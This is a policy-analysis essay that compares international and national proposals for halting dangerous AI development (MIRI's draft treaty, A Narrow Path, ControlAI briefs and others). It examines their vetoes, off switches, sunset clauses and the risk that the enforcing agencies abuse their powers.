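A regulator that can dissolve a company seldom needs to do so. A remark at a licensing meeting may be enough to make an executive drop a project, and it leaves no decision for a court to review. The regulator's independence would make it harder for a minister to use it to punish a critical newspaper's technology supplier, but also harder for parliament to rein it in if members thought it had gone too far.

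### Who holds the off switch

Developers and cloud companies (firms that rent out computing power over the internet) would have to be able to shut down a model on request in an emergency. Cloud companies would also have to know who their customers are. The plan includes hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are controls built into the chips.

It matters a lot who physically carries out the shutdown. If the regulator has to ask a cloud company to do it, somebody outside the agency sees the order and can question it, complain about it or tell a journalist. The company might well comply anyway, since it needs its licence, but it is still a witness with a motive to object. A switch in the chip that the regulator could operate directly would remove that witness.

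There is still a safety argument for removing it. A company that shuts down a popular model loses money and customers, so it might hesitate in the hours when speed matters most. The regulator could hold the switch instead, and companies could sue for damages after a needless shutdown. This would keep the response fast and make misuse expensive, provided that the courts were independent and the regulator's reasons were not secret.

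### Whether the twenty years are a sunset clause

Outsiders often describe the plan's 20 years as the length of the ban. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* summarises the plan as national measures and a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades. A reader could easily conclude that the controls would lapse after that.

The summary of *A Narrow Path* doesn't support reading its 20-year period as a sunset clause. *A Narrow Path* seeks a response that solves the problem "for at least 20 years", and says Phase 0 should be strong enough to prevent superintelligence for that long if governments carry it out correctly. Both statements concern how long the measures should work. The summary gives no date on which a regulator would lose a power, and the words "at least" would be odd in a sunset clause, which needs a fixed date.

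The purpose of Phase 1 also fits this reading. A Narrow Path calls for an international oversight system that "does not collapse over time", and a sunset clause would end that system on a set date unless states agreed to renew it. So the 20 years are a planning horizon, and they do not protect against a ban that stays in force after the reason for it is gone.

A Narrow Path comes closest to ending the controls with the move to Phase 2, when work on powerful but controllable AI can begin in earnest. Before then, states must have prevented rogue superintelligence and built a stable international system. Somebody has to judge whether they have done so, and if that is the body that runs the controls, it will be deciding whether the world still needs it.

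A legislature could turn the 20-year horizon into a sunset clause by adding one sentence to its licensing law, so that the law would end after 20 years unless the legislature voted to renew it. But developers would know the date in advance, and could use the last few years to buy chips, hire researchers and prepare a large training run for the day after the law expired. A government afraid of that might renew the law early and without much debate.

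### The institutions of Phase 1

Phase 1 has three main institutions: a commission to oversee AI internationally, a tribunal to hear disputes, and a joint laboratory called GUARD (the Global Unit for AI Research and Development) to pool the members' research. In its summary, *A Narrow Path* describes what these bodies should achieve, but not how states would appoint the commissioners, count votes or choose judges.

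In principle, a separate tribunal is a clear improvement on MIRI's draft, in which the Council makes the rules, judges breaches and reviews attacks. The size of the improvement depends on who the judges are and which cases they hear. The tribunal would be a weak check on the commission if its judges owed their seats to the commission, or if it heard complaints against states but never against the commission's own staff.

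GUARD has no counterpart in MIRI's draft. It rewards states for joining, since a country that stops its own companies from racing can still share in the results of common research, and perhaps in the prestige. But it also changes the enforcers' motives. An official who closes a private laboratory gains little under a plain ban, but removes a competitor if the same group of states also runs its own laboratory. States with many scientists at GUARD might then support strict enforcement for reasons unrelated to extinction.

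### ControlAI's later briefs

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* turns part of *A Narrow Path* into a short proposal that any country could adopt. The proposal belongs to ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan (DIP), a campaign that applies the principles of *A Narrow Path*, according to *Designing the DIP*. In that document, ControlAI criticises existing plans as secretive, slow and undemocratic, and it takes its own case to lawmakers instead.

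The brief would turn AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced AI, into independent regulators. Britain and the United States opened the first institutes, and more governments committed to the idea at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Companies have let the institutes test their models largely by voluntary agreement, and they may be less frank with a tester that can revoke their licences.

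A Narrow Path proposes three licences. Developers would need a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have to submit a plan for reducing risks that includes how they would shut down a system if it became too dangerous. Data centres and cloud providers would need a compute licence if their capacity exceeded 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be automatic if the application didn't make the model significantly more capable.

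ControlAI's A Narrow Path sets its training threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft bans training altogether. A university that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would break the law under MIRI's rules but would not need a training licence under ControlAI's. ControlAI's compute threshold is about 100 H100s at peak speed, compared with 16 in MIRI's draft. At MIRI's prices, 100 H100s would have cost roughly $3 million in 2025. A data centre that size would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but ten of them together could do it in about four months, so it makes sense to watch sites that are too small for a big run on their own.

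These numbers make the regulator's mandate look narrower than it is. The brief also has four prohibitions, and they apply to models of any size:

- No AI may surpass human intelligence at general tasks.
- No AI may be developed or deployed without a safety case.
- No AI may escape its designated environment. Nor may it use outside systems or networks, even with permission, if the regulator considers the extent of that access unsafe by design.
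- No AI may improve or develop other AI, particularly AI that people did not write directly.

The rule on outside systems is the broadest. An AI assistant that books flights or edits files on a company's server works over a network with the owner's permission, but under the brief that permission is no defence if the regulator thinks the access goes too far. The rule on improving AI could also cover an AI coding tool that helps an engineer write training software. A developer that breaks a prohibition may lose its licences and be prosecuted, and the regulator may delete its systems.

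An AI Safety Board would define the main thresholds and the capabilities that require a licence, so it would set the limits of its own agency's authority. It could also order the shutdown of a model or an application. A Scientific Advisory Group would only advise it. In MIRI's draft, either of two governments that watch each other could at least veto the technical body's decisions. The brief contains no rule on who appoints the board, no appeal for developers and no expiry date for any power.

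Ordinary law would fill some of these gaps in some countries. Even without a special clause in the AI law, an English company could ask the High Court to review a shutdown order, and an American one could challenge it in federal court as arbitrary. A company in a country where judges follow the government's wishes would have no such route. ControlAI wrote this version for use anywhere, including such countries, where the omission matters most because the government is most likely to exploit it.

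The national versions differ slightly. In the American one, ControlAI would have the institute use the licensing process to monitor models and keep the President fully informed of what AI can do and what that means for national security. Companies would thus submit data for a safety check, and the President would learn from it what the country's most advanced AI could do. The British version replaces the AI Safety Board with an AI Security Board, which has the same powers over thresholds and shutdowns.

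By 2026 the organisation was putting more weight on an outright ban. The British bill it drafted is one example, and Miotti argued in June that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If that is right, a treaty would need less force to sustain it than MIRI expects, because states would mostly comply out of self-interest. A simple prohibition also leaves officials less discretion than a licensing system does, as long as the law clearly defines what it prohibits.

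### Caps that an agency can move

The idea of a worldwide limit on computing power predates these plans. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed banning AI above an agreed limit, with jointly tested emergency plans and talks on an agency to enforce the ban.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, put the limit much higher than MIRI later would. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposed caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. About 100,000 H100s at peak speed deliver 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and they would take about four months to reach the training cap. DeepSeek-V3, which MIRI used as a yardstick for its own ban, was trained with about a three-hundredth of the compute that cap allows.

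Aguirre's aim is nevertheless wider than MIRI's. He wants to "close the gates" to both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most human mental work, and to build AI as a tool for people instead. A high cap can serve that aim only if somebody keeps lowering it. An international agency may lower the cap to offset better algorithms, and may raise it if that appears safe, for example once developers can come close to proving safety mathematically. Systems below the cap but above a lower threshold might have to follow international standards.

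The agency would have to use this power often. MIRI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model at Aguirre's cap with 10²⁴ FLOP after a little over six years, and the agency would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year to keep capabilities at the same limit. A university that came under the agency's control this way would think the agency was expanding its remit, even if nobody had abused any power.

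Keep the Future Human allows the cap to be raised, which provides a way to ease the restrictions that MIRI's fifteen articles lack. But provable safety, its example of what could justify raising the cap, is a very high standard. Nobody can prove that today's large models are safe, and an agency that insisted on proof could keep the cap in place for decades while acting in good faith.

Part of the enforcement would rely on the chips. In one method that Keep the Future Human describes, a chip may do only a licensed amount of computing before it needs fresh permission, so whoever issues the licences could shut down a hospital's AI system by not renewing them. This reverses a sunset clause, because the user's permission expires instead of the enforcer's power. An administrator under political pressure might find it easier to leave a renewal request unanswered than to sign a shutdown order, and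 the hospital would find it harder to prove that anyone had made a decision.

Aguirre also relies on the courts. Building or running AI that is at once highly general, capable and autonomous would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Liability for harm would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and joint and several, so they could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies responsible. Safe harbours would exempt less dangerous systems.

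Lawsuits spread enforcement over many people, because any victim can bring one and a judge outside the agency decides it. They are hard to use for general surveillance because they start from actual harm. That also means they can't prevent extinction on their own, since there would be nobody left to sue afterward. But they could make companies more cautious long before then, so that the agency has to intervene less often.

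### A pause that depends on a judgement

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, first outlined the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* magazine in 2024. Scholefield and colleagues set out the full proposal the next year. Development above a compute threshold would require close oversight, including audits of the models and of the company's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development.

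*New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the announcement that accompanied the proposal, describes a pause that begins when the institutes determine that the risks of AI, including loss of control, have become unacceptable. Until then, companies may continue projects that have crossed the threshold. Delay or disagreement among the institutes therefore helps developers, whereas in MIRI's draft a deadlock between the two council members keeps the ban in force.

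A network of institutes divides power more widely than a council of two. But each institute belongs to a government and would sometimes have to judge a company that government favours. The rule for combining the institutes' opinions is therefore decisive. If any one institute could order a worldwide pause, a country behind in AI would be tempted to use this power against the leaders. Requiring all of them to agree would let the country with the leading company block every pause.

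The trigger is also vaguer than a FLOP limit. It covers risks other than loss of control, and "unacceptable" has no fixed meaning. An institute could in good faith count AI-assisted cyberattacks as an unacceptable risk, and one acting in bad faith might count political speech that its government dislikes. A written list of qualifying risks would narrow the mandate without requiring anyone to predict how capable a model of a given size will be.

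### An agency that its members can disable

Only one of these plans, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, treats tyranny by its own agency as a main design problem. It would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) and move most of the world's most advanced computing into a few monitored facilities. Both the organisation and each participating state could watch AI development and halt it if it became dangerous.

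The strategy extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. They argued that a state seeking dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this would deter it, much as the prospect of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack. The multi-sovereign version gives the means of sabotage to an international agency as well as to states, so that the agency can stop a state and states can stop the agency. Its levels of response range from off switches that members operate collectively to intervention by a single state in extreme cases.

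At first, the organisation would make decisions quickly, on the model of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in 1951. The Community's nine-member High Authority could issue binding decisions by majority vote. A court could annul those decisions, and an assembly could force the High Authority to resign. The Community's treaty was limited to 50 years and expired in 2002.

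A Narrow Path lets member states keep the physical ability to disable the system, so a state that had lost every vote and appeal could still resist. The other plans rely on written limits and on someone objecting when those limits are breached.

That protection also creates a risk of wrongful shutdowns. As a rough illustration, suppose 20 states can each halt the facilities, and each has a 20 percent chance of acting if the agency turns tyrannical. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is about 99 percent. But if each also has a 1 percent chance per year of halting the facilities for a bad reason, such as a trade quarrel or a false alarm, the chance that at least one does so is about 18 percent a year, or a wrongful shutdown every five or six years on average. Both figures would be lower in practice because allies would tend to act together or not at all.

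Concentrating the chips also has mixed effects. Inspectors would have fewer places to watch and less reason to search laboratories or homes. But every facility has to be in some country, and that country's army could seize it. Giving other members off switches would partly address this risk, since a seized data centre is worth much less if someone abroad can turn it off.

### Plans that watch less

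Some designs reduce the danger of abuse by monitoring fewer things. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* examines a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Because so few factories can produce them, an agency could check compliance without reading anybody's code or knowing who works for whom. It would be hard to stretch such a mandate to cover newspapers or universities. But the moratorium does nothing about chips that already exist, so it becomes less useful with each month that the factories keep running.

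The same work describes a last-minute plan for governments that act only after an acute emergency. After dealing with the emergency, they would monitor computing worldwide and strictly limit training. With luck, consumer computers would be exempt, but they might not be if dangerous models had already spread widely or if better algorithms had made it possible to train them on ordinary machines. By this logic, a government that wants to spare private computers has a reason to act early, because a ban needs more surveillance as the technology gets cheaper.

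### The plans side by side

In the table, "silent" means the text has no rule on the point, and "not in summary" means the authors' summary of the plan has none. The column on force includes milder kinds of coercion because only MIRI's draft and the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy openly address one state intervening against another.

| Plan | Mandate | What is monitored | Who decides | Who reviews the enforcers | Force and coercion | How the ban ends |
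|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, November 2025 | Superintelligence, training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Chips, training code and data, some researchers | The United States and China, by consensus | The same council; silent on any court or outside auditor | Any party may attack on credible evidence; the council reviews it afterwards | No end date; the council can amend the agreement |
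| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, AI that improves AI or can escape, AI without a safety case | Large training runs, cloud services, chips | National regulators, later also an international commission | A tribunal from Phase 1; its rules are not in summary | National penalties, up to dissolving a company; military force not in summary | Aim of at least 20 years; expiry date not in summary |
| ControlAI, regulator brief | Four prohibitions at any size; licences for training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Training runs, data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, cloud customers | A national AI Safety Board | Silent | Shutdown, deletion, prosecution; silent on military force | Silent |
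| Keep the Future Human | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP, running models above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | AI chips and their use | An international agency, which can move the caps | Courts hear claims against developers; review of the agency not in summary | Refusal to renew chip licences, liability for harm | The agency can raise the caps if it judges that safe |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Development above a compute threshold | Models, information security, company governance | A network of AI safety institutes | Not in summary | Power to pause development; military force not in summary | A pause depends on the institutes' view of the risk |
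| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | Dangerous AI development and misuse | Most advanced computing, in a few facilities | The IOCCR and, separately, each member state | Members and the IOCCR watch each other | Collective off switches; intervention by one state in extreme cases | Joint control is the intended end state; expiry date not in summary |

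## Who could stop an abuse under the written rules

The articles that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI describe voting in enough detail that a reader can trace a hypothetical abuse through the text and see who could have stopped it. This works only in part for *A Narrow Path*, because its summary has no voting rules for its international bodies.

### Principals, agents and what happens by default

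Political scientists call whoever delegates a task the principal, and whoever carries it out the agent. Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney applied this idea to organisations that states create in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006). An agent usually knows more about its work than the principal does, and can use that advantage to do less than the principal wanted or to pursue its own aims. The principal can respond with tighter rules, reporting duties, careful appointments, or threats to cut the budget or dismiss the staff. These tools work less well when the principal is a group, because its members must agree before they can correct the agent.

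In MIRI's draft, the agent is the CTB and the principal is the Executive Council, which for now means the United States and China. The other parties also give up some freedom, but they can't instruct, fund or dismiss the CTB. The two governments that supervise the CTB are also the ones it most needs to police, because most frontier AI development happens in their countries.

| Power | Who starts it | Who can block it | Who reviews it | How it ends | If the two council members disagree |
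|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to a limit | The Director-General | Either council member, certainly from day 31 | The council | It lapses after 30 days without council approval | It lapses |
| Ordinary change to a technical rule | The CTB | Either council member | The council | A later change | The old rule stays |
| Challenge inspection | Any party, or the council | Either council member | The council receives the findings | No time limit in the article | No inspection |
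| Finding that a party broke the rules | Any party can complain | Either council member | Nobody | No procedure in the article | No finding |
| Protective Action | Any party | Nobody | The council, afterwards | Certification, verified surrender, or the attacker's own decision | No finding against the attacker |
| Amendment | The council | Either council member | A review conference that cannot change it | Another amendment | The text stays as it is |

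Disagreement nearly always leaves the status quo in place. This protects a laboratory from a proposed inspection or a ban on its research, but it doesn't help a state that has already been attacked.

### An emergency order that keeps coming back

Suppose the Director-General uses the emergency power to cut the monitored threshold tenfold, to 10²¹ FLOP. The United States welcomes the order, but China thinks it is unnecessary. After thirty days, China withholds its approval and the order lapses. The Director-General issues it again the next morning, and thirteen such orders would cover a year.

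Whether China can veto an emergency order immediately depends on how one reads Article III. One paragraph gives each council member a veto over "decisions by the CTB". If emergency orders count as such decisions, China can cancel each one on the day it is issued. But the paragraph on emergency orders provides that they "remain in effect for thirty days" and mentions the veto only for what happens afterwards. A Director-General who wanted to keep an order in force would argue that the veto applies only from day 31.

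If that argument succeeds, China's only direct remedy is to recall the Director-General, which presumably requires both members to agree. It could also refuse to adopt the next budget, which requires consensus too, but that would stop everything, including the monitoring of American data centres. Reappointment gives China a little more influence, but only during a Director-General's first term, when the Director-General needs both governments' support for a second and so has a reason not to antagonise either.

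A veto player is anyone whose agreement a change requires. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis concluded that policy gets harder to change as veto players multiply or move further apart, and that officials and judges then have more room to act on their own. Any freedom the Director-General has comes from this kind of disagreement. Suppose the United States would ideally put the threshold at 10²¹ FLOP and China at 10²². If the Director-General picks a figure in between, the United States will oppose raising it and China will oppose lowering it, so the two cannot agree on a correction. The ordinary procedure gives the Director-General no such room, because either government alone can restore the old figure, but repeated emergency orders might.

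The order would apply at once to training runs already under way, because the articles have no grace period for them. A university's run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which it had no duty to report before the order, would then be above the monitored threshold. Under Article IV, a government that discovers such a run must report it and halt it until the CTB approves. A hostile state could also argue that the run now falls under the presumption in Article II, which treats unauthorised work above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

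The emergency clause covers "changes", so it allows a Director-General to loosen limits as well as tighten them. Loosening would be hard to justify, since the Director-General must believe that inaction poses a security risk. But if an order raised both the monitoring and ban thresholds far enough, a data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half their peak speed could complete about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the thirty days before the order lapsed, 130 times what the draft normally permits. The resulting model would still exist after the order lapsed, whereas a mistaken tightening would delay some research by a month.

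Both problems have simple fixes. The clause could allow emergency orders only to tighten a limit, and forbid a second order on the same grounds unless the council has approved the first.

### An accused council member

Suppose an engineer tells the Japanese government that China is training a 10²⁵ FLOP model at an undeclared military site. Japan raises the matter under Article XI. China replies by the deadline that the site is used for weather forecasting. Japan doesn't believe it and asks for a challenge inspection.

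China could block an inspection, because every council member must consent and China is a member. China would also have to vote for any finding that it broke the rules, and the remedies in Article XI depend on such a finding. The council would need China's agreement to shut down chips in China remotely, too.

The engineer may also be at risk. Retaliation against a whistleblower violates the agreement, but under Article X such violations go through the same council procedure. If China imprisoned the engineer, the council could find a breach only with China's vote. The promise of asylum would offer more protection because another country can honour it without a vote, but only once the engineer has left China.

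The obvious fix is to bar an accused member from voting. In a council of two superpowers, however, the accused's main rival would then be the only judge. The United States could convict China whenever it liked, and China could do the same to the United States. With or without the rule, a council that small has no impartial member to decide the case.

This was less of a problem in MIRI's earlier text, where a council of fifteen decided on inspections by majority vote, so an accused state could lose the vote. Under Article X of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the agency would also have carried out challenge inspections itself. The November draft leaves most monitoring and inspection to the parties, with the CTB coordinating.

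Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of oversight in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), a study of how the US Congress controls federal agencies. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for misconduct by sampling an agency's activities. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire-alarm oversight because it takes less time and directs legislators' attention to violations that people object to.

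MIRI's draft guards against states hiding AI work by having inspectors and cameras patrol declared data centres and letting whistleblowers raise the alarm about undeclared ones. In the Japanese case, someone raises the alarm, but the response fails. The Director-General might still publicise the danger, since Article XIII lets the CTB release detailed information if that may be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. But the article deals mainly with tests of declared models, and a council member could try to veto the release.

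The United States is much better placed than Japan to stop an abuse. It receives all the CTB's data unfiltered, and China has promised not to interfere with American satellites or hide things from them. American inspectors must sign off on every Chinese training run above 10²² FLOP, and they may refuse to sign. The United States can also veto exemptions for Chinese projects and sales of chip-making machines to Chinese firms, and it can use all these powers without a finding. China holds the same powers over the United States, so each can punish the other quite severely while the formal procedure is stalled.

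Under the draft, Japan needs China's consent to have the site inspected, but Article XII lets it attack the site without anyone's consent if its evidence is credible. Outside emergencies, Japan should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where China also has a veto. Those steps put pressure on China but don't establish what is in the building. Because no ruling would come, the draft's short deadlines give Japan no reason to delay an attack.

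If the engineer had accused a smaller country with no ally on the council, the United States and China could have approved an inspection the same day, and the country would have had to open the site within 24 hours.

### A strike and its review

Suppose the United States bombs a data centre in a smaller country that belongs to the agreement. It publishes the required statement, identifying the target and promising to stop once the chips are gone. The smaller country replies that the centre was running a hospital system and that the real purpose was to hurt a commercial competitor.

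The United States has some control over each of the events that would end the action. It can veto a certification by the coalition, which acts through the council and the CTB. If the target surrenders or destroys its hardware, the article requires verification but doesn't specify who must provide it. Otherwise, the action ends only if the attacker decides to end it.

The victim can complain because Article XI expressly covers misuse of Protective Actions, though a country outside the agreement could not. The council, including the United States, then reviews the strike. It can find the strike unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed only if the United States consents, so it will almost certainly never do so.

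States could disagree about what follows when a review ends without a finding. The other parties have promised not to retaliate against measured actions that meet the article's conditions. Washington would argue that the promise holds because nobody has found a breach. The victim's allies could answer that the promise never covered a strike like this one, and that they may judge the matter for themselves. The draft has no court to settle this, so in practice the outcome would depend on how many states were willing to act on the allies' reading.

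In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Barry Weingast modelled a ruler who faces two groups of citizens and stays in power as long as one of them supports the ruler. If the ruler robs one group and shares the proceeds with the other, the second group has little reason to resist. Limits on the ruler hold only when each group expects the other to resist a breach, whoever the victim is. A written constitution helps because both groups then know in advance what counts as a breach.

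The expectation is hard to create, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an unjustified strike does 30 units of harm to its victim, and joining sanctions against the attacker does 1 unit of harm to the state that joins. A bystander then gains by joining only if doing so lowers its own risk of a similar strike by more than about 3.3 percentage points. A country with large data centres might expect a reduction that large, but one with hardly any AI chips would probably stay out. Each country also has to guess how many others will join, because sanctions by three small states against the United States would achieve little.

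Even when the council is paralysed, other governments can use some of Article XII's wording to judge an attack. They can all apply the ban on annexation in the same way, because it is clear whether troops have left. They can also compare the targets listed in the public statement with what the bombs hit. "Necessary and proportionate" is a much weaker signal, because two honest governments could disagree about whether the bombing of a data centre met that standard.

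The review is more likely to work when neither the attacker nor one of its allies sits on the council, because an ally there can protect an attacker nearly as well as its own seat would. If one small state bombed another on false evidence, the United States and China might both want to punish the attacker, and nothing would prevent them from agreeing to impose sanctions or make it surrender its AI hardware.

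### A wider mandate by agreement of two

The vetoes that cause trouble in the last two cases are meant to stop the enforcing body from expanding its remit, but they do this only while the two governments disagree.

Suppose both members of the council decide that AI-generated political disinformation belongs under the ban. The council circulates an amendment to all parties, and the two members then adopt it. Article XIV sets no minimum period between these steps, so both could happen on the same day. Even if a hundred other governments objected, the amendment would still bind them.

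A government that opposed the amendment could quote the line in MIRI's commentary about support from the parties, but it would probably lose the argument. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words in context, and use drafting history mainly to confirm that meaning or to resolve unclear wording. The wording here is clear. The convention also normally protects a state from amendments it hasn't accepted, but a treaty can provide otherwise, as this one does.

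In Tsebelis's theory, if two veto players want the same thing, one of them adds no constraint. The United States and China disagree about a great deal, but they might well agree on measures that burden everybody else. For example, both have large AI companies that would profit if rivals in third countries had to stop work. If the two governments agreed on such a measure, the council's two vetoes would constrain it no more than one would.

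The two governments may not need an amendment. Under Article II, the CTB's activities may "elaborate" and modify the scope of dangerous AI activities, and the CTB can change the FLOP thresholds by ordinary procedure as long as neither member objects. Lowering a threshold also widens the grounds for force, through the presumption in the same article. The draft doesn't specify who decides which changes are fundamental enough to need an amendment. If the council decides, the same two governments control that decision too.

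An objecting state could withdraw, but it would have to give up or disable its covered AI chips within a year and would lose the right to buy new ones. Few governments would accept that over a disinformation rule. A state would lose less by staying in and not enforcing the amendment. The CTB has no police, so it relies on member states' own officials to enforce each ban. If one country refused, the council could demand its hardware and call for sanctions, but this would be much harder to do against sixty countries refusing together.

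Governments that meant to ignore an amendment would first need to know one another's intentions. The review conference has no power over the text, but it might be useful for finding out how many others felt the same. It is the only meeting to which the articles require the council to invite every party. However, conferences are three years apart, so a new rule could be well established before the governments met.

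Domestic law would restrain the two governments a little. An American court could strike down a national law that carried out the amendment if the law restricted protected speech. That would help Americans, but a Brazilian company under the same amendment would have to rely on Brazilian courts.

### A ban that one member will not lift

Decades into the ban, researchers might announce a reliable way to control a superintelligence. If this convinced American scientists but not Chinese ones, the United States might propose lifting the training limits. If China refused, the ban would continue.

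China might be right to refuse. If the method has a hidden flaw, the veto would save everyone, which is what MIRI wants it to do. But China might also refuse because it is behind in AI and would rather nobody advance. Outsiders could not tell which motive was behind the veto, and the draft does not require members to give reasons.

The conditions for ending the ban are loosely defined, which makes it easier for a government to refuse to end it. Scher and colleagues suggest that, besides a long record of success in alignment research, leaders may want to see progress on unemployment, concentrated power, geopolitical instability and misuse of AI before they lift the restrictions. These are reasonable concerns, but some of them will never go away, so a government that wanted to keep the ban would always have an unmet condition to point to.

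MIRI wants an agreement that can last because nobody knows how hard the alignment problem is. It writes that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. It adds that its agreement would allow a long halt even if leaders later came to think a shorter one acceptable. Under the consensus rule, the halt could end early only if both leaders thought that.

The United States could leave, in theory, but a government that wants to build advanced AI would have no reason to leave if it would lose the hardware by doing so. It would be more likely to break the agreement openly or start a secret project. Scher and colleagues foresee a similar possibility in general terms, in which leaders one day weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds despite the agreement against the risk of nullifying it and building superintelligence themselves.

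The CTB could make smaller changes, such as raising the thresholds gradually or exempting individual projects, but either member can veto each of these too.

### The arithmetic of a veto

Much depends on what happens when governments fail to agree, because unanimous support can be unlikely even when each government is likely to support a proposal. If each government on a council supports a given proposal with probability 0.7, independently of the others, then two governments both support it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and five all support it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17.

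The table applies this to a proposal to widen or end the ban, and then to a sunset clause under which the ban lapses unless the council renews it. The fifteen-member council comes from MIRI's September draft, where it would have confirmed emergency changes by majority vote. Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* required a two-thirds vote for exemptions from the training limits.

| Decision rule | Chance that a proposal to widen or end the ban passes | Chance that the ban lapses at a sunset date |
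|---|---|---|
| Two members, consensus | 49% | 51% |
| Five members, consensus | 17% | 83% |
| Fifteen members, two-thirds majority | 72% | 28% |
| Fifteen members, simple majority | 95% | 5% |

More vetoes make the ban harder to expand and equally hard to repeal. A country that joins the council to protect itself from a growing mandate would therefore also make the ban more permanent. A sunset clause would let any member with a veto end the ban by blocking its renewal. With five members, the ban would have only about a one-in-six chance of surviving its first renewal date, so the clause would be reckless if superintelligence were still as dangerous as MIRI believes.

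Independence, meaning that one government's decision doesn't help predict the other's, is a strong assumption. Real governments read the same research, bargain, and sometimes oppose a plan because a rival likes it. A proposal would pass 70 percent of the time if the two council members always decided alike, and 40 percent of the time if they disagreed as often as these odds permit. For five governments, the possible range is zero to 70 percent.

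The figure of 0.7 would also vary with the proposal. A proposal that helps the United States and harms China might have a 95 percent chance of approval in Washington and 5 percent in Beijing, or about 5 percent overall. One that helps both but harms third countries might have a 90 percent chance in each capital, or 81 percent overall. The veto therefore works well against abuses that one council member commits against the other, but poorly against abuses of everyone else.

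If supporters of a wider mandate could try at five successive conferences, with an independent 49 percent chance each time, they would have about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Supporters of repeal could try just as often, but repeal is usually one large and frightening decision. A mandate can grow in small steps, none of them alarming, and each step then needs consensus to undo. Over decades, rules that formally treat expansion and repeal alike would probably favour expansion.

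Drafters can set a different default for each part of the agreement. If the ban on large training runs lapsed by accident, somebody could train a dangerous model within months, whereas losing the power to interview researchers would deprive inspectors of a source of information until the council restored it. A sunset clause would make sense for the interviews and the monitoring of people's jobs, but not for the training ban. MIRI already applies this reasoning to emergency orders, which expire under its proposal.

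An agency could also weight its members' votes instead of deciding by consensus or one vote per state. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, commodity organisations began to do this after the First World War. Weighting suited them because their functions were narrow and they could easily base the weights on members' exports and imports. A superintelligence agency could base them on chips, since the CTB keeps a register of large chip clusters. But votes in proportion to chips would give most of the power back to the United States and China.

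### Two of the cases under A Narrow Path

The first phase of *A Narrow Path* has no exact counterpart to the repeated emergency order, because a national regulator wouldn't need to repeat it. In ControlAI's later brief on such regulators, the AI Safety Board sets the main thresholds, which have no time limit and don't need anyone else's confirmation.

On the other hand, the people who would notice an abuse are in a better position to challenge it. A company that suddenly needs a licence knows about the new threshold, has lawyers, and loses money every day it waits. In a country with independent courts it can sue, and its competitors and the press will follow the case. McCubbins and Schwartz called this kind of oversight, which relies on complaints from those affected, a "fire alarm". A Brazilian university has no comparable mechanism under MIRI's rules.

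Where courts and regulators take orders from the ruling party, they cannot act independently on warnings of abuse. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, written as part of an exercise to find weaknesses in policy proposals, concludes that the plan would probably struggle in China because it makes unrealistic assumptions about how one-party systems function.

Under MIRI's draft, one refusal to lift the ban can keep everyone under it. The controls in Phase 0 are mostly national laws, which any parliament can repeal without asking Beijing or Washington. This would make it much easier to end a ban that has outlived its reason, but also easier to end one too soon. Once one leading country repeals its law, the others have to fear falling behind, so a single repeal could end the ban everywhere. If five countries each had an independent 70 percent chance of keeping their law, the chance that all five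 laws survived would be only about 17 percent.

The Phase 0 treaty and the Phase 1 international commission are meant to prevent that kind of collapse. They would bring back the veto problem in some form, and how serious it would be depends on whether one state could block a decision to move to Phase 2.

### Why two rivals might be enough

The best argument for MIRI's design is that its central agency could do very little alone. The CTB has no army, police force or intelligence service. Scher and colleagues thought that giving such a body its own intelligence capacity on the scale required would be unprecedented, and also unnecessary because states already have every reason to spy on each other's AI projects. The parties use their own capabilities to carry out inspections. A Director-General who kept reissuing an order would therefore depend on governments to apply it, and if China declined,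 the order would have no effect there.

The two superpowers would be the best able to catch an abuse and the most eager to find one. Each has satellites, spies and a right to all the CTB's data, and each strongly wants to embarrass the other. If an American inspector tried to use a safety check to copy a Chinese company's trade secrets, a Chinese inspector would be in the same building. Few national regulators are watched by such a skilled and unfriendly rival. *AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, the plan with the collective off switches, extends this mutual monitoring to every member state.

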